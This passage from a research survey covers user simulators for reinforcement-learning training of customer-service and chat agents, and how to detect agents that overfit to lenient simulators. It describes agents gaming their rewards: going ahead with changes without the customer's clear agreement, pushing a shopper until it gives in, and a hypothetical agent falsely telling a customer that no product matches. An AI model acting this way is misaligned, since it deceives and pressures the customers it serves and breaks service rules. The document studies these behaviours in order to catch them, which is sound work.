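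It also doesn't show that leniency was the cause. A lower temperature makes a simulated user more predictable, not necessarily more lenient. A shopper who would say "yes" 40% of the time at temperature 1.0 says it less than 2% of the time at 0.1, so lowering the temperature makes some simulated users firmer. The reward was also based on a check of the end state, so a user who gave in would rarely have helped the agent, though one who disclosed information early could have.

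The researchers report no repeat runs or error bars for this comparison. A decline that lasts many training steps is less likely to be chance than one low score, but a second run might peak at a different step or not at all. The drop shows that the agent's skill depended on its training partner, but it doesn't show how the agent would do with customers, because GPT-4.1 isn't a person either.

LOGIGEN's main result needs the same check. Its 79.5% success rate on τ²-bench came from tests in which DeepSeek-V3.2 played the user, as it had in training, while several of the methods it was compared with were tested with GPT-4.1. The main agents were trained at temperature 1.0, the setting that held up better, but that is only indirect reassurance.

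### Other tests with unfamiliar users

Bao and colleagues found a weaker version of the pattern, and it went away. They trained one agent with gpt-oss-20b as the user and another with the larger gpt-oss-120b, then tested each agent with both simulators on τ²-bench retail tasks. Success rates (%) were:

| Simulator in training | Epochs of training | Tested with gpt-oss-20b | Tested with gpt-oss-120b |
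|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 4 | 41.2 | 36.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 4 | 37.3 | 45.1 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 8 | 43.1 | 44.1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 8 | 46.1 | 44.1 |

After four epochs, each agent was ahead with its own simulator, by 3.9 and 8.8 points. After eight, the advantage had disappeared. Each agent trained only once, and the standard deviation of scores between test rounds was as high as 9.5 points, so the early advantage may have been chance. These runs also lasted only 40 steps, whereas the decline in Zeng and colleagues' retail scores began after 600.

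In *MIMESIS*, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) trained one agent with GPT-5.5 as the simulated user and another with their own fine-tuned simulator, then tested both across eight environments with nine other simulated users. The agent trained with GPT-5.5 scored lower with all nine, averaging 26.1 against 29.5. Because the comparison covers only users that neither agent had trained with, it can't show whether the GPT-5.5 agent had overfitted to its simulated user or had learned less overall.

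Agents don't always overfit to the simulator they train with. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that a 30-billion-parameter negotiating agent, rewarded for the economic value of its deals, also did well against hostile counterparties and against stronger ones it hadn't met. Such tests matter for the persuasion agents discussed earlier because, according to *IB-RL* (2026), most research on them trains one agent against fixed data or a fixed simulator.

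Zeng and colleagues recommend more varied simulated users, including ones with different underlying models and personas and ones who interrupt, but they tested only temperature. Variety may not be enough by itself. Suh and colleagues cite research on the cooperative video game Overcooked, which found that agents trained with a population of other agents can settle on conventions that fail with people. In that research, an agent trained with a model of human play coordinated with people successfully.

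### A procedure for detecting exploitation

These results suggest a procedure that developers could follow during training:

1. Keep at least one simulated user out of training.
2. At regular intervals, test the agent with both the training simulator and the held-out one, and plot both success rates.
3. Stop training, or return to an earlier version of the agent, when the curves part.
4. Replay conversations with a firmer user.
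5. Count pushes, questions and dropped constraints in each episode.
6. Read transcripts from before and after any change.

The first three steps detect habits that work only with the training simulator, but they miss any leniency that the two simulators share. The remaining steps are meant to find that shared leniency.

### When do two curves part?

An agent may score lower with a held-out user simply because that user is harder, so a lower score doesn't by itself show exploitation. *SAVOIR* (2026), which trained agents for social conversations, reports that goal scores fell by 10.7% when Gemini 2.5 Pro replaced Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the other speaker, and by 17.8% with Gemini 3 Pro. A more capable partner isn't always harder, though. In a benchmark used in *SocialRL* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.5 scored 57.0% on achieving its goals when paired with the small model Qwen2.5-7B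 and 78.9% when paired with another copy of itself. GPT-5.5 had not trained on the task, so overfitting can't explain the difference.

The useful quantity is therefore the change in the gap since training began:

$$\Delta(t) = \big[S_{\text{own}}(t) - S_{\text{new}}(t)\big] - \big[S_{\text{own}}(0) - S_{\text{new}}(0)\big]$$

Here $S_{\text{own}}(t)$ is the agent's success rate with its training simulator after $t$ steps, and $S_{\text{new}}(t)$ is its success rate with the held-out simulator. If an agent goes from 50% to 80% with its own simulator and from 40% to 70% with the held-out one, $\Delta$ is 0 and there is no sign of overfitting. If the held-out rate rises only to 55%, $\Delta$ is 15 points. The agent has still improved with both simulators, so it may be worth training further. A fall in $S_{\text{new}}$, as in the LOGIGEN experiment, is a much stronger reason to stop.

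Small tests can easily produce a false alarm. With 100 conversations per simulator and success rates of 80% and 70%, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2 + 0.7 \times 0.3}{100}} \approx 0.061$$

or about 6 points, so chance could account for much of a 10-point gap. With 400 conversations it is about 3 points. The true uncertainty is usually larger, because the same tasks appear several times and training itself varies from run to run. Bao and colleagues once measured a success rate of 46.1% for an agent, then tested the same agent twice more and got 37.3% both times. They recommend comparing success task by task, which removes the variation that comes from some tasks being harder than others.

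Choosing the point where the held-out score peaks also inflates that score, since some of the peak is luck. Testing the chosen agent once, at the end, with a third simulator avoids this. Bao and colleagues took a similar precaution with tasks. They fixed the candidate checkpoints before training, chose between them on validation tasks, and reported results on separate test tasks. But they validated with the same kind of user as in training, so their method would not have selected against overfitting to that user.

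### When the held-out user is lenient too

The gap between an agent's success with its training simulator and its success with people has two parts:

$$S_{\text{own}} - S_{\text{people}} = (S_{\text{own}} - S_{\text{new}}) + (S_{\text{new}} - S_{\text{people}})$$

Comparing the two curves measures only the first part. Phan and colleagues' tests on τ-bench suggest that the second part can be much larger. A fixed GPT-5.5 agent succeeded in 82.4% to 84.4% of conversations when three leading commercial models played the user, but in only 63.6% with people. A developer who trained with the easiest of the three models and held out the hardest would see a gap of 2 points and miss the further 18.8-point gap between the hardest model and people.

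The figure for people is the same one that Zhou and colleagues measured with an older agent, GPT-5.2. If Phan and colleagues reused it, some of the difference comes from their agent being better. The three simulators agree with one another either way.

The same problem limits what the LOGIGEN experiment can show about the agent trained at temperature 1.0. That agent did well with both DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-4.1, but if both volunteer their goals, an agent that had stopped asking questions would do well too. The negotiating agent's success against unfamiliar opponents is limited evidence for the same reason, since those opponents are all language models and may give way to the same arguments. Measuring the second part directly requires comparing outcomes with those of real customers.

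### Replaying conversations with a firmer user

A developer without data from real customers can instead build a user that lacks one particular leniency. Each kind calls for a different change to the user and leaves a different sign in the logs:

| Leniency | How the firmer user behaves | What to count |
|---|---|---|
| Early disclosure | Gives only the facts the agent asks for | Specific questions before the first change to the database |
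| Accepting errors | Checks each proposal against its hidden goal | Wrong proposals that the training simulator confirmed |
| Yielding | Refuses unless it hears a new reason, and can leave | Pushes after a refusal, and constraints dropped |
| Silence on broken rules | Sometimes gives no clear "yes" | Changes made without an identity check or a clear "yes" |

Testing an agent on a held-out simulator doesn't reveal these exploits if that simulator is equally lenient, because they work on it too. Its simulated customers still volunteer their price limit, thank the agent for the wrong headphones, or give in when pushed a second time. Rule-breaking that goes unchallenged is the hardest to catch this way, because almost no simulated customer knows the service rules.

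Bao and colleagues found a case of this last kind. They looked at what agents did on τ²-bench retail tasks when masking had removed the user's "yes" to a proposed change. The untrained agent asked again 74% of the time and went ahead 18% of the time. After training with a user whose replies were never masked, the agent went ahead 78% of the time. It had learned to treat the customer's answer as a formality. Neither the reward nor a second cooperative simulator would have revealed this. This is more direct evidence than the earlier calculations that training can make an agent less likely to follow a rule when breaking it leaves the database correct.

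Developers can test this more precisely by replaying from the middle of a conversation than by starting again. They copy the conversation and the database at one point, change the user's next reply, and let the agent continue. In the headphones example, they would make the copies just after the agent remarks that the $110 pair is only ten dollars more. The shopper gives in in one copy and refuses in the other. If the agent offers the refund after the refusal, it can handle a refusal, but if it presses again, it has learned to rely on users who yield.

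Bao and colleagues used this method to study missing information. They continued each copy four times for every change they tried, because a single continuation may succeed or fail by luck. They also found that the program that chose their starting points was wrong in 39 of 150 cases, where the reply hadn't lost any required booking detail, so a developer should check a sample of the starting points by hand.

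Switching to a very firm simulated user can also mislead developers, because an agent's score can collapse when the new user refuses everyone. In *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations* (2026), the same model asking for money got almost everything from one language model and almost nothing from another that had been trained on refusals. Developers can guard against this by also running the untrained agent with the firm user. If the trained agent was exploiting its original user, the switch should lower its score more than the untrained agent's.

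### Counting behaviour and reading transcripts

Developers need to count an agent's tactics throughout training, because these can change while its reward keeps rising. The negotiating agent went through four phases, from naive bargaining to sophisticated persuasion. A rise in pushes per episode would reveal a similar change in a sales agent, even if its success rate looked the same with every simulator.

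The simulated user of Zhao and colleagues labels its own messages, so developers can get some of these counts with little extra work. They could track the labels without using them as a reward. The labels are most useful alongside the end-state check. If a growing share of the episodes that fail the check end with the user confirming the agent's proposal, the agent is finding mistakes that its user accepts. Developers need to compare the label for a change of mind with the hidden goal, because some tasks tell the user to fall back on another option. The program can detect a dropped constraint more reliably by comparing the shopper's $100 limit with the price of what the shopper agreed to buy.

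Developers can use other counts to detect extra work for the user. Bao and colleagues compared an agent trained with 40% of the user's sentences masked to one trained with full replies. When both were tested with full replies, the agent trained with masking drew 28.7 sentences per conversation from the user, compared with 19.1 for the other agent, in no more turns. Unlike a simulated user, a customer may not keep supplying the extra sentences.

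Developers still need to read transcripts to find tactics nobody predicted, because counts cover only the behaviour that someone thought to count. The most informative transcripts come from tasks where the agent succeeds with its training simulator and fails with the held-out one. In the LOGIGEN experiment, for example, comparing the agent's retail conversations with GPT-4.1 from before and after the peak could show whether the agent had stopped asking for details that DeepSeek-V3.2 volunteered, or had only adapted to that model's wording.

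## Can prompting make a simulated user withhold information and resist?

Prompting can make a simulated user withhold information and refuse requests some of the time, but prompted users break their own rules in a large share of conversations. Adding more instructions helps unevenly. Keeping a record of the user's goal outside the conversation helps more, but simulated users still leak information and break their limits.

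### A prompt for the headphones shopper

A prompt meant to prevent early disclosure and yielding might read:

> You are a shopper who wants to exchange some headphones for a noise-cancelling pair.
> 1. Reveal information gradually, as a real person would.
> 2. Mention your $100 limit only if the agent asks about price.
> 3. Refuse any pair that costs more than $100 or lacks noise cancelling.
> 4. If no pair meets both conditions, ask for a refund.
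> 5. If the agent keeps pushing after you refuse, end the conversation.

A model playing this shopper could still slip in several ways:

| What the agent writes | How the shopper slips | Rule broken |
|---|---|---|
| "How can I help?" | Gives the limit and the fallback to a refund at once | 1 and 2 |
| "Anything else I should know?" | Treats this as a question about price | 2 |
| Offers the $90 pair without describing it | Confirms without asking about noise cancelling | 3 |
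| "It's only ten dollars more" | Takes the $110 pair | 3 |
| Offers the $110 pair a fourth time | Refuses politely and stays | 5 |

The rules also conflict. If the agent offers the $110 pair before asking about price, the natural reply is that it costs too much, but that hints at a limit the shopper isn't supposed to bring up. If the agent ignores the request for a refund and keeps pushing, rule 5 makes the shopper leave without the refund. The rules aren't ranked, so the model may resolve these conflicts differently in each attempt.

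### Plain instructions and conditional rules

In *Goal Alignment in LLM-Based User Simulators for Conversational AI*, Mehri, Yang and colleagues (2025) used a prompt close to rule 1. Their simulated user had to "reveal information gradually and naturally as a real person would", invent nothing and finish within 20 messages. Five open models played users on τ-bench and on a harder set of booking tasks that the researchers built, with GPT-4o mini as the agent. A judge model checked the user's behaviour after every turn.

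In the retail domain, the simulated users pursued at least 96% of their task objectives but kept only 37% to 46% of their behavioural rules, such as "you are a private person and reveal little about yourself". One slip counts as breaking the rule for the whole conversation, so a user that keeps a rule with probability 0.92 in each message keeps it through ten messages only 43% of the time.

*ARGUS* measured leaks and broken limits more directly. One of its baselines is the simulator from τ²-Bench, which is already prompted to disclose information progressively. A judge model found a constraint violation in 44.8% of this simulator's retail conversations. A violation means revealing something too early, mentioning the instructions, or accepting an option that the scenario forbids. The judge's prompt includes an example close to the headphones case, in which a user with a strict $100 budget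 accepts $110. The three faults share one score, so the figure doesn't separate early disclosure from yielding.

Having the model check itself made little difference. The violation rate was 46.4% when the model reasoned privately before each reply, 42.8% when it could reject its own draft and try again, and 46.6% when it also wrote a reflection and a revised reply. A model that misses a leak while writing may well miss it while checking.

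A simulated user can also break a conditional rule without affecting the result. In one booking task, the user was supposed to ask for trains after 23:30, drop that limit if there were none, and then ask for departures after 05:28 if the new search returned too many. The simulated user skipped the last step and picked the right train from a list of ten. The booking was correct, so the agent got full credit without doing the extra search.

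Telling a simulated user to leave when annoyed relies on it to judge when to end the conversation, which simulated users do badly. Mehri and colleagues sorted the failures in about 50 conversations and found that 21% were wrong endings. Some users stopped before the agent had replied, and others carried on until they ran out of turns. Chen told simulated customers that they might lose interest, which corrected their average level of engagement, but tested this only on single messages. The prompted shopper in ConvApparel was free to leave but was still too patient.

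### Users who are difficult but not firm

Another option is to prompt for difficult behaviour in general. Shim, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents*, a paper for the ICLR 2026 machine-learning conference, defined four kinds:

- Unavailable requests: the user wants something the agent's tools can't do, such as a window seat when the booking tool has no seat option.
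- Tangents: the user brings up unrelated topics and complains if the agent ignores them.
- Impatience: the user may turn angry when the agent reports a failure or takes too long. The probability rises each time, and an angry user stays cynical for the rest of the conversation.
- Incomplete messages: the user writes something like "Book train, 2", or sends a message cut off halfway.

They produced these behaviours with extra model calls around a τ-bench-style simulator. For example, one call writes the tangent and another checks whether the agent responded to it. Success rates (%) on τ-bench were:

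| Agent | Cooperative user | Unavailable requests | Tangents | Impatience | Incomplete messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 45.5 | 41.7 | 39.5 | 45.1 | 45.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 41.4 | 36.8 | 32.3 | 37.6 | 39.3 |
| Qwen3-30B | 27.9 | 26.6 | 20.4 | 24.8 | 30.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 21.8 | 18.5 | 14.7 | 17.8 | 16.4 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 12.0 | 10.0 | 6.8 | 8.8 | 8.0 |

Tangents hurt performance the most, and impatience had almost no effect on the strongest agent. Part of the drop in performance comes from the 30-step limit on each conversation. Agents apologised far more to angry users, which used up steps without advancing the task.

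Describing the behaviours in the prompt alone made users less difficult for the agent than using extra model calls did. Shim and colleagues tested GPT-4.1-mini on booking tasks from MultiWOZ, an older collection of travel dialogues, with simulated users who combined two difficult behaviours. Across the six combinations, the agent succeeded in 88.3% of tasks on average when the user had only a prompt and 80.9% when it had the extra model calls. With a cooperative user, the rates were 93.5% and 92.7%. Nine annotators preferred the users with extra model calls in about 70% of comparisons, so the added difficulty didn't make them less believable.

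These users are harder to deal with, but they don't withhold anything. A tracker records which parts of the goal the user has stated. If the user tries to end the conversation with something unsaid, the tracker makes the user state the rest, and another model call blocks an ending while the agent still has work to do. The researchers also reran any conversation in which the user never stated the whole goal. This makes the test fair to the agent, but a headphones shopper built this way would reveal its $100 limit even if the agent never asked, and it wouldn't walk out however angry it became.

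Training on these users did make agents more robust. Shim and colleagues fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Qwen agent on example MultiWOZ conversations and then measured its success (%) with each kind of user:

| Users in the training conversations | Cooperative | Unavailable requests | Tangents | Impatience | Incomplete messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative only | 91.6 | 61.2 | 83.1 | 85.1 | 73.0 |
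| Difficult kinds added in equal shares | 93.5 | 85.7 | 87.4 | 89.6 | 78.4 |

The average rose from 78.8% to 86.9%, mostly because the agent coped better with requests that couldn't be met. An agent that had seen only cooperative users had little practice in saying that something can't be done. However, these agents learned by imitation rather than reinforcement learning, and the test users came from the same simulator as the training users.

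### Tracking the goal after every turn

Mehri and colleagues trace many failures to simulated users losing track of their goals. In their sample, the most common failure was confusing or forgetting part of the goal (33%), followed by contradicting a limit or a known fact (23%), such as by inventing credit card details. The other three categories were the wrong endings, running out of turns (12%), and giving too much weight to one part of the goal (11%). None of the five covers revealing information too early.

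Their remedy, User Goal State Tracking, splits the goal into parts and gives each a status. For the headphones shopper, the record might look like this:

| Category | Example | Status at the start | What changes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| User profile | Name and email address | Aligned | Misaligned for good after one contradiction |
| User policy | Reveals little unless asked | Aligned | Misaligned for good after one slip |
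| Task objective | Exchange the headphones | Incomplete | Attempted, then complete |
| Requirement | Costs at most $100 | Incomplete | Attempted, then complete |
| Preference | Would like a black pair | Misaligned | Aligned once the user states it |

"Attempted" covers a user who tried properly but met an obstacle outside its control, such as an agent that couldn't help. A language model updates every status after each turn. In the simplest version of the method, called inference-time steering, the simulated user receives the latest record before writing each reply, with no change to the model itself.

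Mehri and colleagues tested this on five models and three sets of tasks. The average score across the five categories rose in 11 of the 15 combinations, stayed the same in one and fell in three. The largest gain was 5.4 points and the largest loss 9.1. The share of behavioural rules kept (%) is closer to the question of withholding. In retail it was:

| Simulated user | Prompt only | Goal repeated every turn | Goal and statuses every turn |
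|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 40.8 | 38.2 | 47.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.8 | 38.2 | 52.6 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 39.5 | 63.2 | 56.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 40.8 | 40.8 | 48.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 46.1 | 55.3 | 59.2 |

Every model kept more rules with the statuses than with the prompt alone, but the best model still broke about two in five. The percentages all fit a total of 76 rules, which would make the smallest gain only five rules. The judge was also least reliable on behavioural rules, agreeing with human annotators on 72.7% of them, compared with 85.7% of statuses overall.

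The record can miss leniency. A preference counts as satisfied once the user has stated it, so a shopper that states all its preferences in its opening message gets full marks for them. The paper describes no way for a preference to become misaligned again, so the shopper would apparently keep those marks even if it later gave in.

The researchers then trained small models to do the tracking themselves. They used Llama-3.3-70B, with steering, to generate 1,000 conversations that included written reasoning about the goal. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B to imitate these conversations, then trained both further with GRPO, giving a reward of 0.5 for each category a reply satisfied. The Qwen model's average score on the booking tasks rose from 61.3 to 75.4, the largest gain in the study.

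The models improved less consistently at keeping rules. In the airline domain, which they hadn't trained on, the share of rules kept rose from 49.2% to 63.9% for Qwen and from 41.0% to 62.3% for Llama. In retail, which supplied half of the training goals, Qwen ended at 38.2%, below where it started, and Llama at 47.4%, below what steering alone had achieved. The reward may be partly responsible, since a reply can earn credit for stating a preference even if the agent hasn't asked about it.

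### Keeping the agenda in a program

ARGUS also keeps a record of the goal, but in a data structure that the model can change only through fixed operations. Before the conversation, GPT-5.1 converts the hidden goal into a user profile and a list of tasks, and separates what the user wants from what the user should do if something goes wrong. The tasks go onto a stack, a list in which the top item is handled first.

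Each of the user's turns then has two phases. In the first, the model reads the agent's message and updates the stack. In the second, it writes a reply based on the updated stack. With the headphones shopper, a conversation might go like this:

1. The stack holds one task, exchanging the headphones for a noise-cancelling pair at no more than $100. Attached to it is a condition: if the agent reports that no pair qualifies, ask for a refund.
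2. The agent asks for an email address. The model uses PUSH to put "give email address" on top of the stack, replies, and later uses POP to remove the item.
3. The agent writes that it is searching the catalogue. The model uses WAIT, which leaves the stack unchanged.
4. The agent reports that nothing qualifies. The model uses MODIFY to change the exchange into a refund, and the reply asks for one.

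The stack stops the shopper from forgetting the refund, but it doesn't hide the price limit. The model that writes the reply sees the whole agenda, including goals that aren't due yet, so withholding still depends on that model following instructions. No operation enforces a refusal either. If the agent remarks that the $110 pair is only ten dollars more, the right operation is WAIT, and the model has to write the refusal itself.

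The researchers judged simulators with 12 pass-or-fail tests in four groups: faithfulness to the facts, adherence to constraints and conditions, completion of the goal, and format. A conversation passes a group only if it passes every test in it. The overall score, called the Composite Behavioral Score, is the harmonic mean of the four pass rates, $p_1$ to $p_4$:

$$\text{score} = \frac{4}{1/p_1 + 1/p_2 + 1/p_3 + 1/p_4}$$

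A low score in one group lowers the harmonic mean more than it would lower an ordinary average. A simulator with 95% in three groups and 35% in the fourth scores 66.5, below one with 80% in all four. The judge was Qwen3-235B, which also played the agent. Its agreement with human labels was 0.81 overall, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, but only 0.60 on constraint violations.

The table compares ARGUS with the plain τ²-Bench prompt when the same model plays the user:

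| Model playing the user | Retail score, plain → ARGUS | Retail agent success (%) | Airline score, plain → ARGUS | Airline agent success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50.3 → 72.5 | 44.4 → 51.6 | 59.8 → 69.0 | 40.4 → 42.4 |
| Qwen3-30B | 65.1 → 85.6 | 44.6 → 61.1 | 62.6 → 82.6 | 42.0 → 42.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 68.1 → 85.6 | 32.6 → 53.8 | 72.2 → 80.9 | 45.2 → 40.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 73.1 → 91.3 | 50.4 → 64.4 | 75.1 → 87.0 | 47.2 → 42.4 |

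On booking tasks from MultiWOZ, ARGUS beat the plain prompt with only three of six models.

In retail, constraint violations fell from 44.8% of conversations to 21.7%. Failures to apply an if-then rule fell only slightly, from 13.7% to 11.7%, although human annotators often disagreed about what counted as one. Among conversations in which the agent succeeded, 33.6% had at least one user fault with ARGUS, compared with 48.1% to 60.6% with the other simulators.

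A more faithful simulated user isn't necessarily harder for the agent. In retail, agents succeeded more often with ARGUS, even though its users broke fewer constraints. This is probably because a plain simulator also makes mistakes that hurt the agent, such as leaving out part of its request.

Some of the improvement comes from better prompting. Giving the plain simulator the same parsed goal as ARGUS raised its retail score by 11.3 points with Qwen3-30B and 3.5 with Gemma. Adding the behavioural rules from the ARGUS prompt instead raised the score by 3.7 points with Qwen3-30B and lowered it by 0.5 with Gemma. With both additions the scores were 78.0 and 76.1, still short of 85.6. But ARGUS costs about 1.2 cents per conversation with Qwen3-235B, five times as much as the plain prompt.

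To cut the cost, the researchers trained Qwen3-8B to run both phases. They kept a training example only if a step-by-step evaluator found no fault in it, then used the same evaluator to provide the reward for reinforcement learning. The simulator scored 85.8 in retail and cost about 0.1 cents per conversation.

The usual way to collect such examples is to keep conversations in which the agent succeeded, which favours lenient users. In some of the steps that passed this filter but failed the evaluator, the user had leaked information and made the task easier. When an ordinary fine-tuned simulator was switched from this filter to the evaluator, the simulator's retail score rose from 62.3 to 66.8, and the agent's success rate with it fell from 47.0% to 43.8%.

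Reinforcement learning made simulators better at following constraints and conditions but more likely to end conversations too soon. The researchers suspect that the simulators learned to stop early because each further step risked a penalty.

### Why instructions weaken

In a long conversation, a simulated user has more chances to break its rules, and the rules at the top of its prompt make up a shrinking share of its context. Mehri and colleagues cite earlier evidence that models drift from their instructions as conversations grow longer. In their retail test, repeating the goal every turn helped Gemma and Llama-3.3-70B substantially but did little or nothing for the other three models, which suggests that forgetting isn't the whole problem.

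More complicated goals don't always make a simulator perform worse either. In ARGUS's tests, the plain simulator scored 70.7 on the easiest quarter of retail tasks and 69.9 on the hardest. Many mistakes therefore probably happen because the model fails to apply a rule that is still in its context.

A trained agent causes a different problem because it changes which messages the simulated user receives. Suppose an agent knows 20 ways of pressing the headphones shopper to buy the $110 pair. The shopper gives in to one 60% of the time and to each of the others 1% of the time. An untrained agent that picks at random succeeds about 4% of the time, so the shopper looks firm.

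Suppose the agent is then trained with an agreement reward, given only for a sale. The simulated user gives in 4% of the time at first, so a group of eight attempts contains at least one sale about 28% of the time. If exactly one attempt ends in a sale, it gets an advantage of about +2.65, and it probably used the wording that works. Training makes that wording more common until the agent uses it nearly every time, and the simulated user, with the same prompt, then gives in 60% of the time. The "stubborn" jurors in Wei and colleagues' persuasion experiment lost their resistance in a similar way.

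Adding conditions to the prompt can give a trained agent something else to exploit. In one ARGUS retail task, the shopper wants a keyboard with a backlight but will accept one without if the agent reports that nothing matches. The shopper can't see the catalogue, so an agent rewarded for sales could learn to falsely report that nothing matches, and a simulator that follows its conditions perfectly would accept every time. ARGUS warns that agents could learn to exploit loopholes in simulators, but the study didn't train an agent to test whether its own simulator can be exploited.

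## Does fine-tuning the simulated user make it less lenient?

Fine-tuning a simulated user on real people's messages makes it reveal its goal more gradually. In the best-controlled study, it also led to a chat assistant that people preferred. There is much less evidence that it makes the simulated user firmer. A simulated shopper can write like a real person ("hmm thats a bit much") and still buy $110 headphones when pushed again. Most studies of fine-tuned simulators measure how human the messages look, and few measure what the simulated user does next.

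### Learning the user's side of the conversation

A chat model learns to write an assistant's replies. UserLM, which Naous, Laban and colleagues introduced in 2025 in *Flipping the Dialogue*, swaps the roles and learns to write the user's messages. Suh and colleagues built a simulator in the same way from WildChat, the collection of real people's chats with ChatGPT:

1. They removed duplicates, conversations not in English, and openings that many users had pasted in. This cut about 838,000 conversations to about 301,000.
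2. A language model read each conversation in full and wrote a short summary of what the user wanted. In one case this was to convert a website into a PDF.
3. The summary went into the simulator's prompt, followed by the conversation. Training made the user's real messages more probable and ignored the assistant's.
4. A marker after the user's last message taught the simulator when to end the chat.

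For a conversation with $n$ user messages, training minimises

$$-\sum_{t=1}^{n+1}\log P(u_t \mid z, u_1, a_1, \dots, u_{t-1}, a_{t-1})$$

where $z$ is the summary, $u_t$ is the user's message at turn $t$, $a_t$ is the assistant's reply, and $u_{n+1}$ is the end marker.

In the PDF conversation, the user gets a list of steps, asks whether the assistant can do the conversion itself, learns that it can't, and leaves. A simulator fine-tuned on such chats is trained on examples of people leaving without what they came for, whereas a role-played simulator has only an instruction that allows it. This benefit depends on the messages coming from people, and the Fudan researchers' simulator for documents and maths was trained on users played by another model.

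Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural*, tested UserLM-8B, an 8-billion-parameter version, on 2,000 goals taken from real chats. They split each goal into one to seven parts and recorded when the user stated each part. In conversations of up to six turns, real users had stated 56% of their goal by the end of their first message. Two prompted models, GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, had stated 70% to 77% by then. UserLM-8B didn't state its goal this early, but it had stated only 68% of it by the end of the conversation.

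It also had trouble staying in role and ending conversations correctly. Only 47.6% of its conversations passed a check that it didn't copy its instructions, repeat itself or start writing as the assistant. Only 37.5% finished with the end marker, and in one example it ended the chat before stating all its requirements. Zhou and colleagues saw similar role confusion on τ-bench, where a simulated customer might open by introducing itself as a customer service agent.

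A simulated headphones shopper that never mentions its price limit, even when asked directly, is faulty, and the agent may get a reward of 0 for a mistake it couldn't avoid. The figures from Gul and colleagues don't separate this fault from realistic withholding because they cover only what the user said, not what the assistant had asked.

### Training one assistant against different users

Suh and colleagues tested whether a fine-tuned user leads to a better assistant. They trained copies of the same model, Qwen2.5-3B, with the same algorithm and the same two model judges, and changed only the simulated user. All the main simulators came from Qwen2.5-14B:

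- One was role-played throughout, with a prompt and a summary of a real user's intent.
- Another was role-played but began each conversation with a real user's opening message.
- A third also received a random personality, such as impatient, prone to typos or inclined to ask side questions.
- The fourth was fine-tuned on WildChat and also began with a real opening message.

Every attempt in a GRPO group faced a simulated user with the same personality, so that an attempt couldn't get a high advantage just because it was paired with an easier user.

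The researchers then recruited 283 people for writing tasks: a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement. Each participant chose a topic and chatted for at least five turns with two unnamed assistants, whose replies appeared side by side. After each turn, the participant picked the better reply, and the conversation continued from that reply.

| Comparison | Win rate | 95% confidence interval |
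|---|---|---|
| Trained with role-played user, against untrained | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9% |
| Trained with fine-tuned user, against untrained | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8% |
| Trained with fine-tuned user, against trained with role-played user | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1% |

Training against the role-played user, which took roughly 100,000 simulated conversations, had no detectable benefit for people, even though that user's prompt told it to be vague at first and let the assistant ask for details. Training against the fine-tuned user brought a modest but detectable gain. Participants described the resulting assistant as more personal and natural, though some marked it down for long responses when they wanted something brief.

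Participants in the human study compared only the assistants trained with the first and last simulators on the list. The fine-tuned simulator also used real opening messages, so we can't tell from this study how much of the gain came from fine-tuning. The researchers' other test, WildBench, separates the two effects. It uses 1,024 real WildChat conversations in which the assistant writes the last reply, and three models that weren't involved in training check that reply against a list of about 11 requirements.

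| Simulated user in training | Requirements met | Win rate against untrained assistant | Win rate of the fine-tuned user's assistant against this one |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 51.1% | – | 68.4% |
| Role-played throughout | 53.6% | 55.4% | 63.9% |
| Role-played, real opening | 56.6% | 59.9% | 60.0% |
| Role-played, real opening and personality | 57.7% | 61.3% | 58.5% |
| Fine-tuned | 61.5% | 68.4% | – |

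Real openings account for 3.0 of the 7.9 points between the simplest role-played user and the fine-tuned one, and personalities account for another 1.1. The remaining 3.8 points are the best estimate of what fine-tuning added. WildBench probably overstates this gain, because its conversations come from the same source as the simulator's training data. The gain was smaller in the human study, whose participants had no connection to that source, but they also did different tasks.

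The advantage was largest in creative writing (12.9 points), role-playing (11.8) and editing (10.2). The researchers found no significant difference in maths and coding. They suggest that success depends mostly on the assistant's ability when a task has a correct answer, and on following what the user wants when it doesn't. Customer service involves both, so neither result can be used to predict how much a τ-bench agent would gain.

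A larger role-played user didn't reliably help. Assistants trained with Qwen3 models of 14 and 32 billion parameters playing users with personalities scored 57.5% and 59.2% on the requirements, against 57.7% with the original. With fine-tuned users of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, the scores were 60.7%, 61.5% and 64.8%. The assistant trained with the 32-billion-parameter fine-tuned user beat the one trained with the 14-billion version in 56.8% of comparisons, but the 14-billion version had no clear lead over the 7-billion one (51.9%). Suh and colleagues suggest that a larger model captures real users' messages better when fine-tuned, whereas a larger role-played model only becomes more fluent.

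### Gains that didn't reach people

Suh and colleagues also paired each assistant with simulators it hadn't trained with. One was a second fine-tuned user, built from later WildChat conversations with newer assistants. The two judges from training scored the conversations, here on a scale of 0 to 100:

| User in the test | Untrained assistant | Trained with role-played user | Trained with role-played user, real opening and personality | Trained with fine-tuned user |
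|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-played throughout | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Role-played, real opening and personality | 63.1 | 79.8 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
| Fine-tuned | 60.9 | 72.9 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| Fine-tuned on later chats | 61.1 | 73.0 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

The assistant trained with the fine-tuned user did best in every row, including with role-played users it had not encountered before. In conversations with the fine-tuned user, its lead over an assistant trained with a role-played user grew as the conversations got longer.

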